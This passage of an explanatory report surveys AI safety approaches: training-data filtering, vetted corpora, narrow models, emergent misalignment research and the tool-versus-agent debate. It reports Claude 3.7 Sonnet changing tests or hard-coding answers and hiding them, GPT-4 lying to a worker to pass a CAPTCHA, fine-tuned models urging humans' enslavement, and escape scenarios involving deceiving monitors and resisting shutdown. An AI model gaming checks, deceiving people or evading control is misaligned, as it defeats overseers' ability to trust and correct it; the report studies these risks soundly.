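Lee and colleagues argue that a model refuses more precisely when it has learned the dangerous answers. They varied how many of the hazardous answers in training were correct, and the models that retained more of the knowledge were better at refusing only the hazardous questions. Rathi and Radford's filtered models learned to refuse very well, but on a coarser task. They had to distinguish medicine from everything else, while Lee and colleagues' models had to distinguish hazardous biology from closely related harmless biology. The filtered models were poor at the finer task of telling neurology from infectious disease.

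With Token Inoculation, the model still contains the dangerous knowledge but refuses to share it, and this refusal is harder to bypass than usual. The method offers no protection if the weights leak or the company publishes them, because anyone who can retrain the model or insert the marker can recover the knowledge.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot has tried removing hacking material from a model close to the best available, and published a comparison. In October 2026 it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that builds on its earlier Kimi K3. K3 had nearly 3 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. The US standards agency NIST reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in tests by British and American government institutes.

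Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot saw the model's hacking ability rise during its later training. The company traced this to security material in the general training text and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where the model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

Moonshot then gave the models recently disclosed flaws in real software and counted how often they could exploit them. Constantin (2026) reports the results in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*:

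| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material kept | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |

The removal doubled the new model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. Without it, the model would have scored 57.2 points higher than its predecessor, K3, so the removal took away only about a sixth of the gain. The released model still scores 47.7 points higher than K3 and is far better at hacking.

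This was a much weaker intervention than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot started from a model that had finished its main training and could already exploit some flaws, so K3.1 Pro isn't an example of a model that never learned the subject. Programming skill also transfers to hacking, because someone who understands how a program manages memory already knows much of what they need to break it. Moonshot could hardly remove that knowledge from a model it sells for programming. Filtering may suit biology better, because more of the danger there lies in particular facts.

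Maier reports that Moonshot did not want open models to exceed the hacking ability already available in closed ones. A modest cut in hacking ability could meet that standard, depending on what other companies have released.

### Filtered models and vetted corpora

Data filtering keeps a model from learning dangerous information in training, while source restriction keeps it from looking that information up. Suppose someone has 100 dangerous questions. An unfiltered model could answer 40 from memory and 70 using pages on the open web, including 35 it could answer either way. Suppose also that the model never refuses, filtering works perfectly, and the vetted corpus contains nothing dangerous. The table shows how many questions the model could answer under each combination of filtering and source restriction.

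| | Vetted corpus | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| **Unfiltered model** | 40, all from memory | 75, from memory or web pages |
| **Filtered model** | 0 | 70, all from web pages |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Removing both risks takes both measures, because vetting the corpus deals with dangerous documents and filtering the training data deals with what the model remembers.

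Most source-restricted products, including the hospital's assistant, are in the top left. An instruction to use only the leaflets may reduce the 40 but won't reliably bring it to zero.

A filtered model with web search answers nearly as many questions as an unfiltered one. A user could have found the same web pages without the model, so it adds less than you would expect from that result. It might still save them a lot of time by finding and explaining the right page.

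The bottom-left combination is the safest, but only if someone has vetted the corpus for danger as well as accuracy. Users who can upload their own files could bring in a document that the operator would have kept out.

Once a model's weights are published, anyone can download it and connect it to any documents they like, so a vetted corpus protects only people who use the operator's own version. The effects of filtering the training data stay with the model, at least until someone spends the money to undo them.

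Filtered models can still use information in documents they are given. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running a model on its own servers could therefore train one filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive research only for users it trusts. Restricting the model's sources would then be a real control on dangerous knowledge, because the model would have little such knowledge of its own.

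### Working out what is missing

A capable enough model might reconstruct what the filter removed. Models can already connect facts from separate parts of their training. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes earlier work in which a model was trained on statements that a fictional chatbot called Pangolin speaks German, and then answered in German when asked to play Pangolin. In another experiment, each training example gave only part of the information, such as an unnamed city's distance from one known city, and models combined the examples to identify the city.

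This ability may grow as models improve. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o learned descriptions of invented chatbots and could then identify which one had written sample replies, though not for every kind of behaviour. The smaller GPT-4o mini couldn't do it at all.

The filtering experiments have so far found the opposite trend. Rathi and Radford's filtering became more effective as their models grew, and Maiwald and colleagues saw the same in protein models. But the largest of these models had 3 billion parameters, roughly a thousandth as many as Kimi K3. Rathi and Radford say the trend could reverse in very capable models, which might learn a subject from a few passages the filter missed or from a handful of search results.

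They argue that filtering would still help, because a model that had to work out a dangerous method would need to reason at length, and a monitor could read that reasoning. *Out-of-Context Abduction* warns that a model can also combine facts from its training without writing anything down. Both could be right, since a model might link two facts silently but need to write out its work to plan a long procedure. There is also some information a model can't work out by reasoning, because people learned it only by running an experiment.

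None of these studies has run a fair test, which would mean training a large modern model on data filtered from the start and then giving it plenty of time to reason about the missing subject.

### The cost to medicine and security

The people who lose most from filtering are often those who work to prevent the harm. Vaccine researchers need to know about viruses, and staff who protect a hospital's network need to know how attackers get in. Moonshot made a similar argument for leaving much of K3.1 Pro's ability in place, saying that open models can help people check old software that rarely gets a security review.

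O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of general ability, but standard exams might not detect a gap in a specialist's field. They also warn that removing so much text could have effects their tests missed. The drawbacks were clearer when researchers tested neighbouring subjects. Token filtering and DETER both made models somewhat worse at biology, and the gated model refused nearly a third of harmless virology questions.

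Rathi and Radford propose making two versions of a model, a filtered one for the public and a complete one for people the company trusts. Their experiments suggest that a developer could add the missing material late in training without starting again. Maiwald and colleagues describe another approach, concentrating the sensitive knowledge in a small set of parameters that the developer can delete from the public copy.

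Either way, the company has to decide whom to trust. A large research hospital could probably prove that it needs the complete model, but a volunteer who maintains widely used free software might find that harder.

Two versions wouldn't help the leaflet assistant with its hardest question. To warn patients about drowsiness, overdoses and mixing medicines with alcohol, it needs much of the information someone would want in order to secretly sedate another person. Filtering out that information would make the assistant worse at its job, and the leaflets contain some of it anyway, so the hospital has to rely on the assistant to decline harmful requests.

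## Can a capable model be narrow, and is a narrow model harmless?

Data filtering takes one subject out of a broad model. A developer could also do the opposite and build a model that is good at one subject and little else. The hospital's leaflet assistant would then contain no information about explosives or hacking, and the hospital wouldn't need prompts and classifiers to keep it on topic.

Hardly anyone builds language models to be narrow from the start. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) point out in *On the creation of narrow AI* that the best systems in any one field today are good at nearly everything. The best models at mathematics, for example, also know about Roman history and home cooking. Companies usually make a specialised model by fine-tuning a general one. This may just be convenient, since one general model can serve many customers, but strong narrow models might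 also be hard to make. The three MIT researchers looked for reasons why they might be.

### Skills that depend on simpler skills

The researchers invented a puzzle in which hard tasks combine easy ones. Each example is a string of 0s and 1s. The first few digits are switches, and each switch controls a fixed set of positions in the rest of the string. A neural network has to determine whether the number of 1s is odd or even, counting only the positions whose switch is on. The network isn't given the positions for each switch, so it has to learn them from examples with answers.

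Suppose switch A governs positions 1 and 4, switch B governs positions 2 and 6, and the rest of the string is 101101. With only A on, there are two 1s, so the answer is "even". With only B on, there is one, so the answer is "odd". With both on, there are three, so the answer is "odd".

The main experiment had four switches, each governing four of 64 positions. In the hard task all four switches were on, so 16 positions counted. The researchers trained 40 small networks on a mixture of the hard task and the four easy ones, with only a fifth of the examples coming from the hard task. Twenty-seven of the networks learned the hard task within two billion examples, typically within 200 million. When the researchers trained on the hard task alone, none of the 40 learned it in as many examples.

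The puzzle gives no credit for being nearly right. A network that has found 15 of the 16 positions still guesses correctly only half the time, so it gets no sign that it is close. There are 635,376 ways to choose four positions out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. A network that has learned the easy tasks can avoid the larger search, because it only has to combine four answers it already has:

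$$x_1\oplus x_2\oplus\cdots\oplus x_{16}=p_1\oplus p_2\oplus p_3\oplus p_4.$$

Here the $x$'s are the 16 digits, $p_i$ is the answer for switch $i$ alone, and $\oplus$ gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. Networks with two hidden layers could combine the four answers in the second layer. They learned much faster than networks with one hidden layer and succeeded more often (27 times out of 40, compared with 19).

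If language works even roughly like this, a model trained only on medicine leaflets would be limited by the narrow range of its text as well as the small amount. Answering a patient's question depends on simpler skills, such as following a negation, which a model may learn more easily from ordinary writing on many subjects.

Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived", and in most real subjects partial knowledge does help. They note that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad collection of text. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) cites a comparison in which specialised models predicted gene expression (how active a gene is) better than general-purpose DNA models did, although fine-tuning might close the gap. Narrow training seems to work where a field has plenty of its own data and the system doesn't need to hold a conversation.

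### Cutting a general model down

A developer who can't train a narrow model directly could start with a general one and shrink it. Pruning deletes parts of the model, such as individual neurons, and usually includes further training to recover lost performance. Distillation trains a new, smaller model to imitate the large model's output probabilities. For example, the large model might assign "tablet" a 70% chance of being the next word and "capsule" 20%, which gives the small model more information than the correct word alone would.

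To choose what to prune, the researchers measured how much the loss on the wanted subject changed when they removed each part $g$:

$$s_g=\left|\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta)-L(\theta_{-g})\big]\right|.$$

Here $\theta$ is the full set of parameters, $\theta_{-g}$ is that set without part $g$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over examples of the wanted subject. The parts with the lowest scores were deleted first.

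This would work neatly if each skill had its own neurons, but in the puzzle networks it often didn't. The researchers trained networks on two hard tasks, then pruned as much as they could while keeping the ability to do one of them. A little further training could often restore some of the other ability, though how much varied a lot between networks. Results improved when they trained the network on the wanted task before pruning, with a penalty that pushed whole neurons' weights towards zero. In the network they show, the unwanted ability didn't come back after this, however much or little they pruned.

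They also tried to turn Llama-3.2-1B, a small general model from Meta, into a specialist in Python programming. Pruning with further training gave better results for a given size and amount of data than either distillation or training from scratch. The same method also did better on a much simpler task, recognising handwritten even digits. The comparison doesn't include the text Meta had already used to train Llama, but a company that can download a general model doesn't need to count that text either.

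The more important finding for safety is that random pruning worked about as well as careful pruning after further training. The scores had not identified a group of "Python neurons" that could be kept while the rest were discarded. The researchers also didn't test what the pruned models could still do outside Python. A smaller model that does well at Python may have lost its other skills, or it may have kept enough of them for someone to restore with a little training.

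Michaud and colleagues connect this to an open question about what makes general models capable. If a model's ability comes from many separate mechanisms, each for its own kind of task, a developer should in principle be able to extract a few of them. If it comes from one general method of reasoning, it may be hard to make a narrow model as strong as a general one.

### 40,000 toxic molecules

Some capable narrow systems already exist, and one has alarmed its makers. MegaSyn, a program from the small American firm Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, proposes molecules that might work as drugs. A conference on chemical and biological weapons asked the firm to speak about how someone might misuse such software. To prepare, the firm's scientists made the program reward toxicity, which it normally penalised. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*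 reports that MegaSyn proposed 40,000 molecules in under six hours on a 2015 Mac. They included known chemical weapons and new molecules with even higher predicted toxicity. The scientists made none of the molecules and did no further work on the results.

*Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), a news item from King's College London, a co-author's university, describes all 40,000 molecules as "highly toxic", which goes too far because nobody tested them. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug-design methods, more carefully says the case showed how easily someone could redirect the search, not how toxic the molecules were. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes repeatedly found that what seemed possible in theory failed in practice.

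Even so, the case is a good counterexample to the idea that a narrow system must be harmless. A program that can steer away from toxic molecules can also steer towards them, so MegaSyn's one specialty was enough to make it dangerous, without any knowledge of hacking or persuasion.

The usual chatbot safeguards wouldn't have helped either. A chatbot can refuse a written request, or a filter can block it, but these scientists changed a scoring rule in their own software. Sean Ekins, the firm's chief executive, suggested offering such programs only through an online interface that keeps toxicity low and limits who can use it. That would restrict how people use the model without making the model itself less dangerous.

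### Specialist biology models

People are now having the same argument about AI models for biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an analysis that found 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries and assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that 23% of leading tools had high misuse potential and that 61.5% of these were fully open source. If both figures refer to the 57 tools, 13 had high misuse potential and eight of those 13 were fully open source, so the 61.5% is less precise than it looks. The analysis found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to get, which suggests that developers weren't systematically holding back the riskier ones.

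The Safety Report cites another survey that found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 biological tools, and says that safeguards for specialised tools tend to lag behind those for general-purpose AI. Many of the 375 tools may not need safeguards. The forum post *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* points out that a catalogue can record a model's size and availability without showing what it enables people to do. But some of these models are powerful. Researchers have used one to generate a heavily modified virus, though it infects bacteria, not people.

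*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a warning from scientists at several universities that developers often release biology models without basic safety assessments. The scientists worry about what people will do with these models. The article also quotes experts who worry about unpredictable behaviour and would still prefer systems built for one research purpose, like Google DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold, to agents that plan and act independently. Misuse is a concern with general models too. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people may have used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons.

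Specialist biology tools have usually required training to use, which gives some protection against misuse by amateurs. General agents may weaken that protection by helping people choose a tool, run it and interpret the results. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, argues that combining agents with these tools may create risks that neither technology poses to the same degree alone. It also cites early experiments suggesting that safeguards inside a tool won't be enough, because an agent may bypass them. A safety test of the tool by itself could therefore miss much of the risk.

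### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a general model into a specialist can change its behaviour well outside the speciality. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code that had a security flaw. The team then asked the model unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that the training examples never warned the user about the flaws, and that the resulting model sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans. Betley's team calls this emergent misalignment.

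Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each field, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Models fine-tuned on either kind of wrong answer became broadly misaligned, while those fine-tuned on correct answers did not. One model, trained on bad advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtle errors, which a company checking its training data is more likely to miss, caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

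Rates of misalignment depend heavily on the training data. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned two small models on three kinds of bad advice, but mixed in an equal amount of ordinary chat. Only one of the six resulting models showed significant misalignment, at a rate of 18%, give or take eight percentage points. Wang and colleagues completely suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code by then training on 200 harmless examples. A company can probably fix the problem if it tests for it, but might not notice it if it tests its medicines chatbot only on questions about medicines.

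The leading explanation is that the model learned to imitate many kinds of characters, including villains, from its original training text. Bad advice resembles what a malicious character would say, so fine-tuning on it strengthens that character, which then also appears in answers on other topics. Using a sparse autoencoder, Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o's internal activity. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar experiments on four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and the web pages most closely connected with these features included many stories about villains.

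Li, Dai and colleagues dispute this explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). Before any fine-tuning, they compared the model's internal activity on 822 test questions with its activity on the training questions. The less similar the activity, the less evil the model's answers were after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data. They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions, which smooths out much of the variation between single questions. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, cut misalignment by an average of 52.5%. If fine-tuning had switched the whole model to an evil character, the format shouldn't have mattered so much.

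Other researchers doubt that the effect is as robust or as sinister as it first seemed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that misalignment had seemed to disappear almost at once with further training largely because the training answers differed in length. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* describes asking a copy of the insecure-code model what it would do as ruler of the world and getting the answer that it would make kindness mandatory.

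The disagreement matters for restricted products because, if Li and colleagues are right, bad training data does the most harm on questions similar to that data, which are the questions a specialised assistant is meant to answer. A topic filter on a medical assistant could block its bad advice about robbing banks but not its bad advice about medicines.

Using good data may not avoid the problem entirely. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on answers from an online chemistry forum. Even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though less than the most downvoted ones. This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' result for correct advice, but the difference may be due to using forum posts instead of answers written by GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues also looked for a training schedule that would teach a model risky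 financial advice without the wider effect, but no schedule they tried made a meaningful difference.

None of this is evidence against models that really are narrow. GPT-4o was still a general model after its training on insecure code, and it retained everything it had learned about villains. If the persona explanation is right, a model that had never read about villains would have no villain character for fine-tuning to strengthen. Emergent misalignment is a reason to doubt that fine-tuning makes a general model safely narrow, and it slightly strengthens the case for building narrow models from the start.

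### What a narrow system can't do

The best argument for narrow systems concerns loss of control, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes as advanced AI operating outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. Michaud and colleagues, citing a 2019 report by Eric Drexler, suggest that a system needs a wide range of skills to operate by itself in the world. A world of narrow tools might therefore carry less of this risk.

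In many scenarios, a system that escaped from its operators would have to recognise that they might shut it down, make a long plan to prevent this, mislead anyone watching and find other computers to run on. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins can be excellent at its job without any of these abilities, and lacking even one might be enough to prevent its escape. A person who misuses a narrow program can supply the skills it lacks, but a program acting alone has nobody to do that. MegaSyn could therefore be dangerous when misused and still pose almost no risk of escaping human control.

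The Singapore Consensus recommends separately tracking abilities such as copying itself, resisting shutdown or improving the software that runs the system. In August 2026 it reported growing evidence of abilities that could undermine control, but judged them still insufficient for a loss of control. Developers could test a system they call narrow for the same abilities, and finding none would be much better evidence of safety than the label. The Consensus also warns that people could lose control by deliberately releasing highly agentic systems, and narrow products wouldn't prevent that.

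The argument depends on a system having few skills, but companies usually call a product narrow because it covers few subjects. An assistant that only manages a hospital's computer network has a narrow subject, but it may need to plan, write code and get into other machines. One that only negotiates drug prices needs to work out what other people want and persuade them. The leaflet assistant has the narrowest subject of the three and needs none of these skills, but if it runs on a general model, it probably has most of them.

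## The argument that tools become agents

The leaflet assistant remains a tool largely because the hospital has connected it only to a screen. Several writers on AI argue that such restraint won't last, because systems that act will be more useful than systems that only advise. If they are right, a restricted product could be safe and still have little effect on a market that has switched to agents.

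### Google Maps and the self-driving car

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised the distinction between tools and agents in a 2011 discussion. He developed it in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI and, in his view, assumed that such AI would be an agent. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints this part of his critique.

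His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it, and the software has no reason to trick anyone into taking that route.

Karnofsky describes tools and agents as programs with the same first step. Each finds the action $a$ with the highest score $S$, given a fixed set of data $D$:

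$$a^*=\arg\max_a S(a,D).$$

A tool then explains $a^*$ to a person, along with the alternatives and their likely consequences, while an agent carries $a^*$ out. A self-driving car could calculate its route exactly as Google Maps does, and differ only in that it also drives the route.

Karnofsky argued that programmers can leave out the instruction to act because they write the second step. He expected even very advanced AI to work this way by default, like nearly all the software he knew.

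Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, disputed that default in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. Computers reallocate memory without the user's permission, and cars apply stability control without first suggesting it to a skidding driver. Most software acts without consulting the user, but people notice the exceptions. He also thought AI programmers would generally rather work on self-driving cars than on route planners.

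Yudkowsky seems right about ordinary software, but this doesn't refute Karnofsky's point that the two steps are separable. Unfortunately, if a tool and an agent differ only in the last step, anyone who has a good tool is close to having an agent.

### Without the words "tool" and "agent"

The difference between a tool and an agent is hard to state without using either word. One possible test is whether the system or a person performs the last step. By that test, a thermostat is more of an agent than Google Maps, because it turns on the heat itself, while Google Maps leaves the driving to people. Yet people don't worry about thermostats, and when thousands of drivers follow Google Maps' directions, they change the traffic across a whole city.

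Another test is whether the system has a goal. A route planner minimises travel time, which sounds like a goal, and Karnofsky accepts that one could describe any set of actions as maximising something.

It helps more to ask what the system optimises its answer for. Yudkowsky points out that "show the user a plan" is only English, and that a programmer has to turn it into mathematics. One careless version would choose the report $r$ that leads to the best outcome once somebody has read it:

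$$r^*=\arg\max_r \mathbb{E}[\text{outcome}\mid \text{the person reads } r].$$

This system cannot act on the world directly, so it acts through its reader. Yudkowsky borrows an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that death is certain and close because it has predicted that this reply will drive the patient to suicide. The suicide gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction come true.

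Designers can avoid this mistake. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) points out that a system can look for the plan that would work best if someone followed it, without also trying to get them to follow it. Google Maps, for example, looks for the best route without trying to make the driver take it. But Drexler warns that competition may still favour systems whose messages are appealing in harmful ways. A chatbot trained on users' approval is already somewhere between the two designs.

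Drexler also concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. A hospital choosing a product can still usefully ask who performs the last step. Its staff can't easily see what training has optimised an assistant to do, but they can check whether it has access to the prescription system.

### Gwern's four premises

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made the best-known case against relying on tools in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Put as premises, it runs:

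1. Agents act faster and more cheaply, because no person has to approve each step.
2. Agents also become more capable, because they choose what to look up, what to compute and what to learn from.
3. Competitors will therefore adopt agents.
4. Some people's decision to hold back will achieve little, because others will go ahead.

The premise about speed rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose software takes time $t$ to prepare a repeat prescription and a pharmacist takes time $h$ to approve it. Removing the pharmacist makes the process faster by a factor of

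$$\frac{t+h}{t}=1+\frac{h}{t}.$$

If the software and the pharmacist each take a minute, removing the pharmacist makes the process twice as fast. If better software takes only six seconds, removing the pharmacist makes it 11 times as fast, because the pharmacist's minute now accounts for nearly all the delay.

Gwern's clearest example is high-frequency trading, in which a firm that waited for human approval would lose to every firm that didn't. People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, human judgment was valuable at first, but by about 2007 games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

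One objection to this argument is that the minute a pharmacist spends approving a prescription can prevent a costly error. Suppose that minute costs €1, and one prescription in 1,000 contains an error that the pharmacist would catch and that would otherwise cost €5,000. Approval is then worth €5 per prescription, and the hospital should keep it. But if the software improves until only one prescription in 10,000 contains such an error, approval is worth 50 cents, which is less than it costs. The objection therefore weakens as the software improves, unless the law requires a pharmacist or the rare error is catastrophic.

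A person's approval is also only as useful as their ability to check what they are approving. Yudkowsky imagines a system that recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. Nobody could confirm this by reading the sequence. A laboratory could make the protein and test it, but that is slow.

### Choosing what to learn from

Economic arguments for agents were already common. Gwern added the more ambitious premise that agents will also be more intelligent than tools.

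Suppose a laboratory wants to find the lowest effective dose of a drug, to the nearest milligram, between 0 and 1,000 milligrams. Each test gives a clear yes or no. If somebody picks the doses at random, the laboratory will need on the order of 1,000 tests. If the software picks each dose, it can start at 500 and halve the remaining range every time, so ten tests are enough, because $2^{10}=1{,}024$. For a toy problem like this one, choosing the data cuts the number of tests needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ from about $1/\varepsilon$ to about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

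AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is a more impressive case. It first learned to predict moves in records of human games. Then it played against itself, exploring positions no human game had reached, and improved from professional to superhuman strength.

Gwern also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer, which makes it a tool, so the best agent can't be worse than the best tool. The proof assumes that the agent can learn when not to act, and it leaves open the possibility that the best agent is only as good as the best tool.

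The word "action" is too broad in this premise. Gwern counts it as an action when a model chooses which words to attend to, how long to compute or which examples to train on. A system can do all of these and still only display its answer. AlphaGo learned by acting, but only inside a simulated game, and it could advise a human player without placing a stone. The argument gives good reasons to use agent-like methods to build a tool, but weaker reasons to give the finished tool control over anything. Drexler makes a similar distinction when he describes agents as "products, not development tools".

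Gwern answers that no sharp boundary separates a program from its surroundings. A model that can choose its own searches will do better if it can also search the web, and better still if it can run code or order an experiment. That is plausible for a research assistant, but the leaflet assistant could get much of the benefit within its own corpus, for example by rewording its search when the first passages don't contain the answer.

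General models are also some evidence against the premise. In *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a forum discussion from 2023, one participant thought both sides had been fairly wrong. AI had become far more general than supporters of tools expected, yet it was still "extremely non-agentic". The participant had expected that a system would need agency to become so capable, but language models had done so mostly by predicting text.

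### Competition and restraint

The same discussion shows how quickly the evidence on adoption changed. Another participant thought AI was clearly heading towards agents, and promised to admit being very wrong if the leading systems were still "basically autocomplete" five years later. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said the world "is demanding and building" agents.

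Gwern's explanation is that people want results, not advice. A traveler wants to be at the destination, and directions are a poor substitute. Military users have a further reason to prefer agents, since the US Air Force has struggled to recruit and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones.

Drexler accepts that when a defence system has seconds to stop a missile, the need for speed favours letting the machine decide. But he expects people to keep control of strategic decisions, where quality matters more than speed. If an AI system can make excellent decisions, it can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose between. People can spend years deliberating even over a strategy that calls for an immediate response, as they have with American nuclear strategy.

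This argument works well for the decisions of generals and chief executives. It applies less well to the decisions that restricted assistants handle, such as refunds and repeat prescriptions, which are frequent, small and urgent to the person waiting. Companies have strong reasons to automate those first. Gwern allows that regulation and fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop" adoption, so the claim is about a constant pressure, not an inevitable result.

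The last premise has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. Bengio makes the same comparison for AI companies and countries that cut corners on safety to keep up with rivals. Suppose two firms can each sell tools or agents. The table shows one firm's yearly profit in millions, after any accident costs.

| | Rival sells tools | Rival sells agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm sells tools** | 6 | 1 |
| **Firm sells agents** | 9 | 3 |

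The firm earns more by selling agents, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both sell agents and earn 3 each, although each would have earned 6 if both had sold tools.

If a regulator imposes a penalty of 4 for selling agents, the second row becomes 5 and −1, and tools are the better choice in both columns. When people told Karnofsky in 2012 that developers would build agents in a race for power, he similarly replied that this called for security measures to stop anyone launching unsafe agents. Enforcement could be difficult, though. A government can probably monitor the training of the strongest models, because it takes a great deal of money and computing, but a developer can connect an existing model to an email account in an afternoon.

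The hazard also determines whether other people's choices undo a firm's restraint. If one hospital keeps its pharmacist and another doesn't, the first hospital's patients are still safer from wrong doses. But one reckless developer might be enough to endanger everyone if a very capable agent could escape human control. Gwern's last premise is therefore strong for loss of control and fairly weak for wrong doses.

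### Three pressures that people confuse

The phrase "tools become agents" covers at least three different processes. Gwern mostly describes one in which customers ask for more automation and a company adds it one convenient feature at a time. This can happen even if the system itself has no tendency to become an agent.

Training could also produce agent-like behaviour that nobody asked for. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that AIs "tend to get more driven" as developers train them to be more effective. To finish a long and difficult task, a model has to keep going after setbacks and find ways round obstacles, so training on such tasks rewards both.

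Their examples include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025. When it had to write code that passed certain tests, it sometimes wrote code that simply returned the values needed to pass, or it changed the tests. Some users reported that it put these cheats where they were harder to find. Neither Anthropic nor its customers wanted this, but training had presumably rewarded code that passed.

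That is decent evidence that training can instil behaviour the developer didn't choose. It is weaker evidence of a lasting drive, because a shortcut that ends with the task doesn't show planning beyond it. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite a test in which GPT-4 falsely claimed to have a visual impairment to get a human worker to solve an "I'm not a robot" puzzle. A participant in the 2023 discussion read GPT-4's tests differently, noting that the testers seemed to have to "coax and prod" the model into acting like an agent at all.

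Drexler expects training to have nearly the opposite effect. If developers optimise a system hard for one bounded task, optimisation removes any effort the system wastes on other things. Such a system would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". This argument is convincing for a translation program, but less so for a model that developers train on thousands of different long tasks, because persistence and working round obstacles help with nearly all of them.

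The remaining process could begin with the tool's advice. In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, imagines asking a tool for the best plan to achieve some goal with its owner's resources, which include the tool itself. If the tool is very capable, the best plan for almost any goal may be to let it pursue that goal directly. This needn't be explicit in the plan, which might only have people consult the tool often and always follow its advice, with much the same effect.

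Commenters on the post objected that tools stop when they have answered. If you ask Google Maps the way to Tunbridge Wells, one wrote, it doesn't send you to Timbuktu. Armstrong replied that a tool can stop after suggesting one plan, and that plan can still turn it into an agent. He is right, but the example points to a limit on his argument. Google Maps chooses only among routes, so it can't suggest that it take over the driving. Armstrong's problem arises only when the possible answers include changes to the system's own role and the system has enough information about itself to evaluate them. He accepted that his argument clearly held only in a toy setting, and that nobody yet knew how far it applied to real ones.

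A harmless version is also possible. A hospital manager might ask a general model how to reduce missed doses, and the model might sensibly recommend connecting the assistant to patients' phones and letting it reorder their pills. It could do so without a hidden motive, and the manager may well agree.

### What reaches an assistant that only answers from documents

| Pressure | What it requires | Effect on the leaflet assistant |
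|---|---|---|
| People add autonomy | A customer who wants it and a company willing to sell it | Strong, because new features are easy to add |
| Training rewards goal-directed behaviour | Training on long or difficult tasks | Indirect, through the general model underneath |
| The best plan gives the system more power | A request for a plan, and freedom to recommend changes to itself | Very weak while it only answers questions about medicines |

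Armstrong's problem hardly arises for an assistant that answers patients' questions from medicine leaflets. A patient who asks whether ibuprofen is safe with blood pressure tablets isn't asking for a plan, and the leaflets contain no advice to give software more authority.

The hospital's assistant runs on a general model, which its developer has probably also trained to complete long tasks for other customers. The assistant therefore has the habits that training produced, even if the hospital doesn't need them. It can't do much with them because it can only display text, but they can still affect its answers. Yudkowsky and Soares mention models that make something up after being told to say "I don't know", apparently because a confident answer is more like the text they were trained on. Someone reading the leaflet assistant's answers would see this as an ordinary hallucination.

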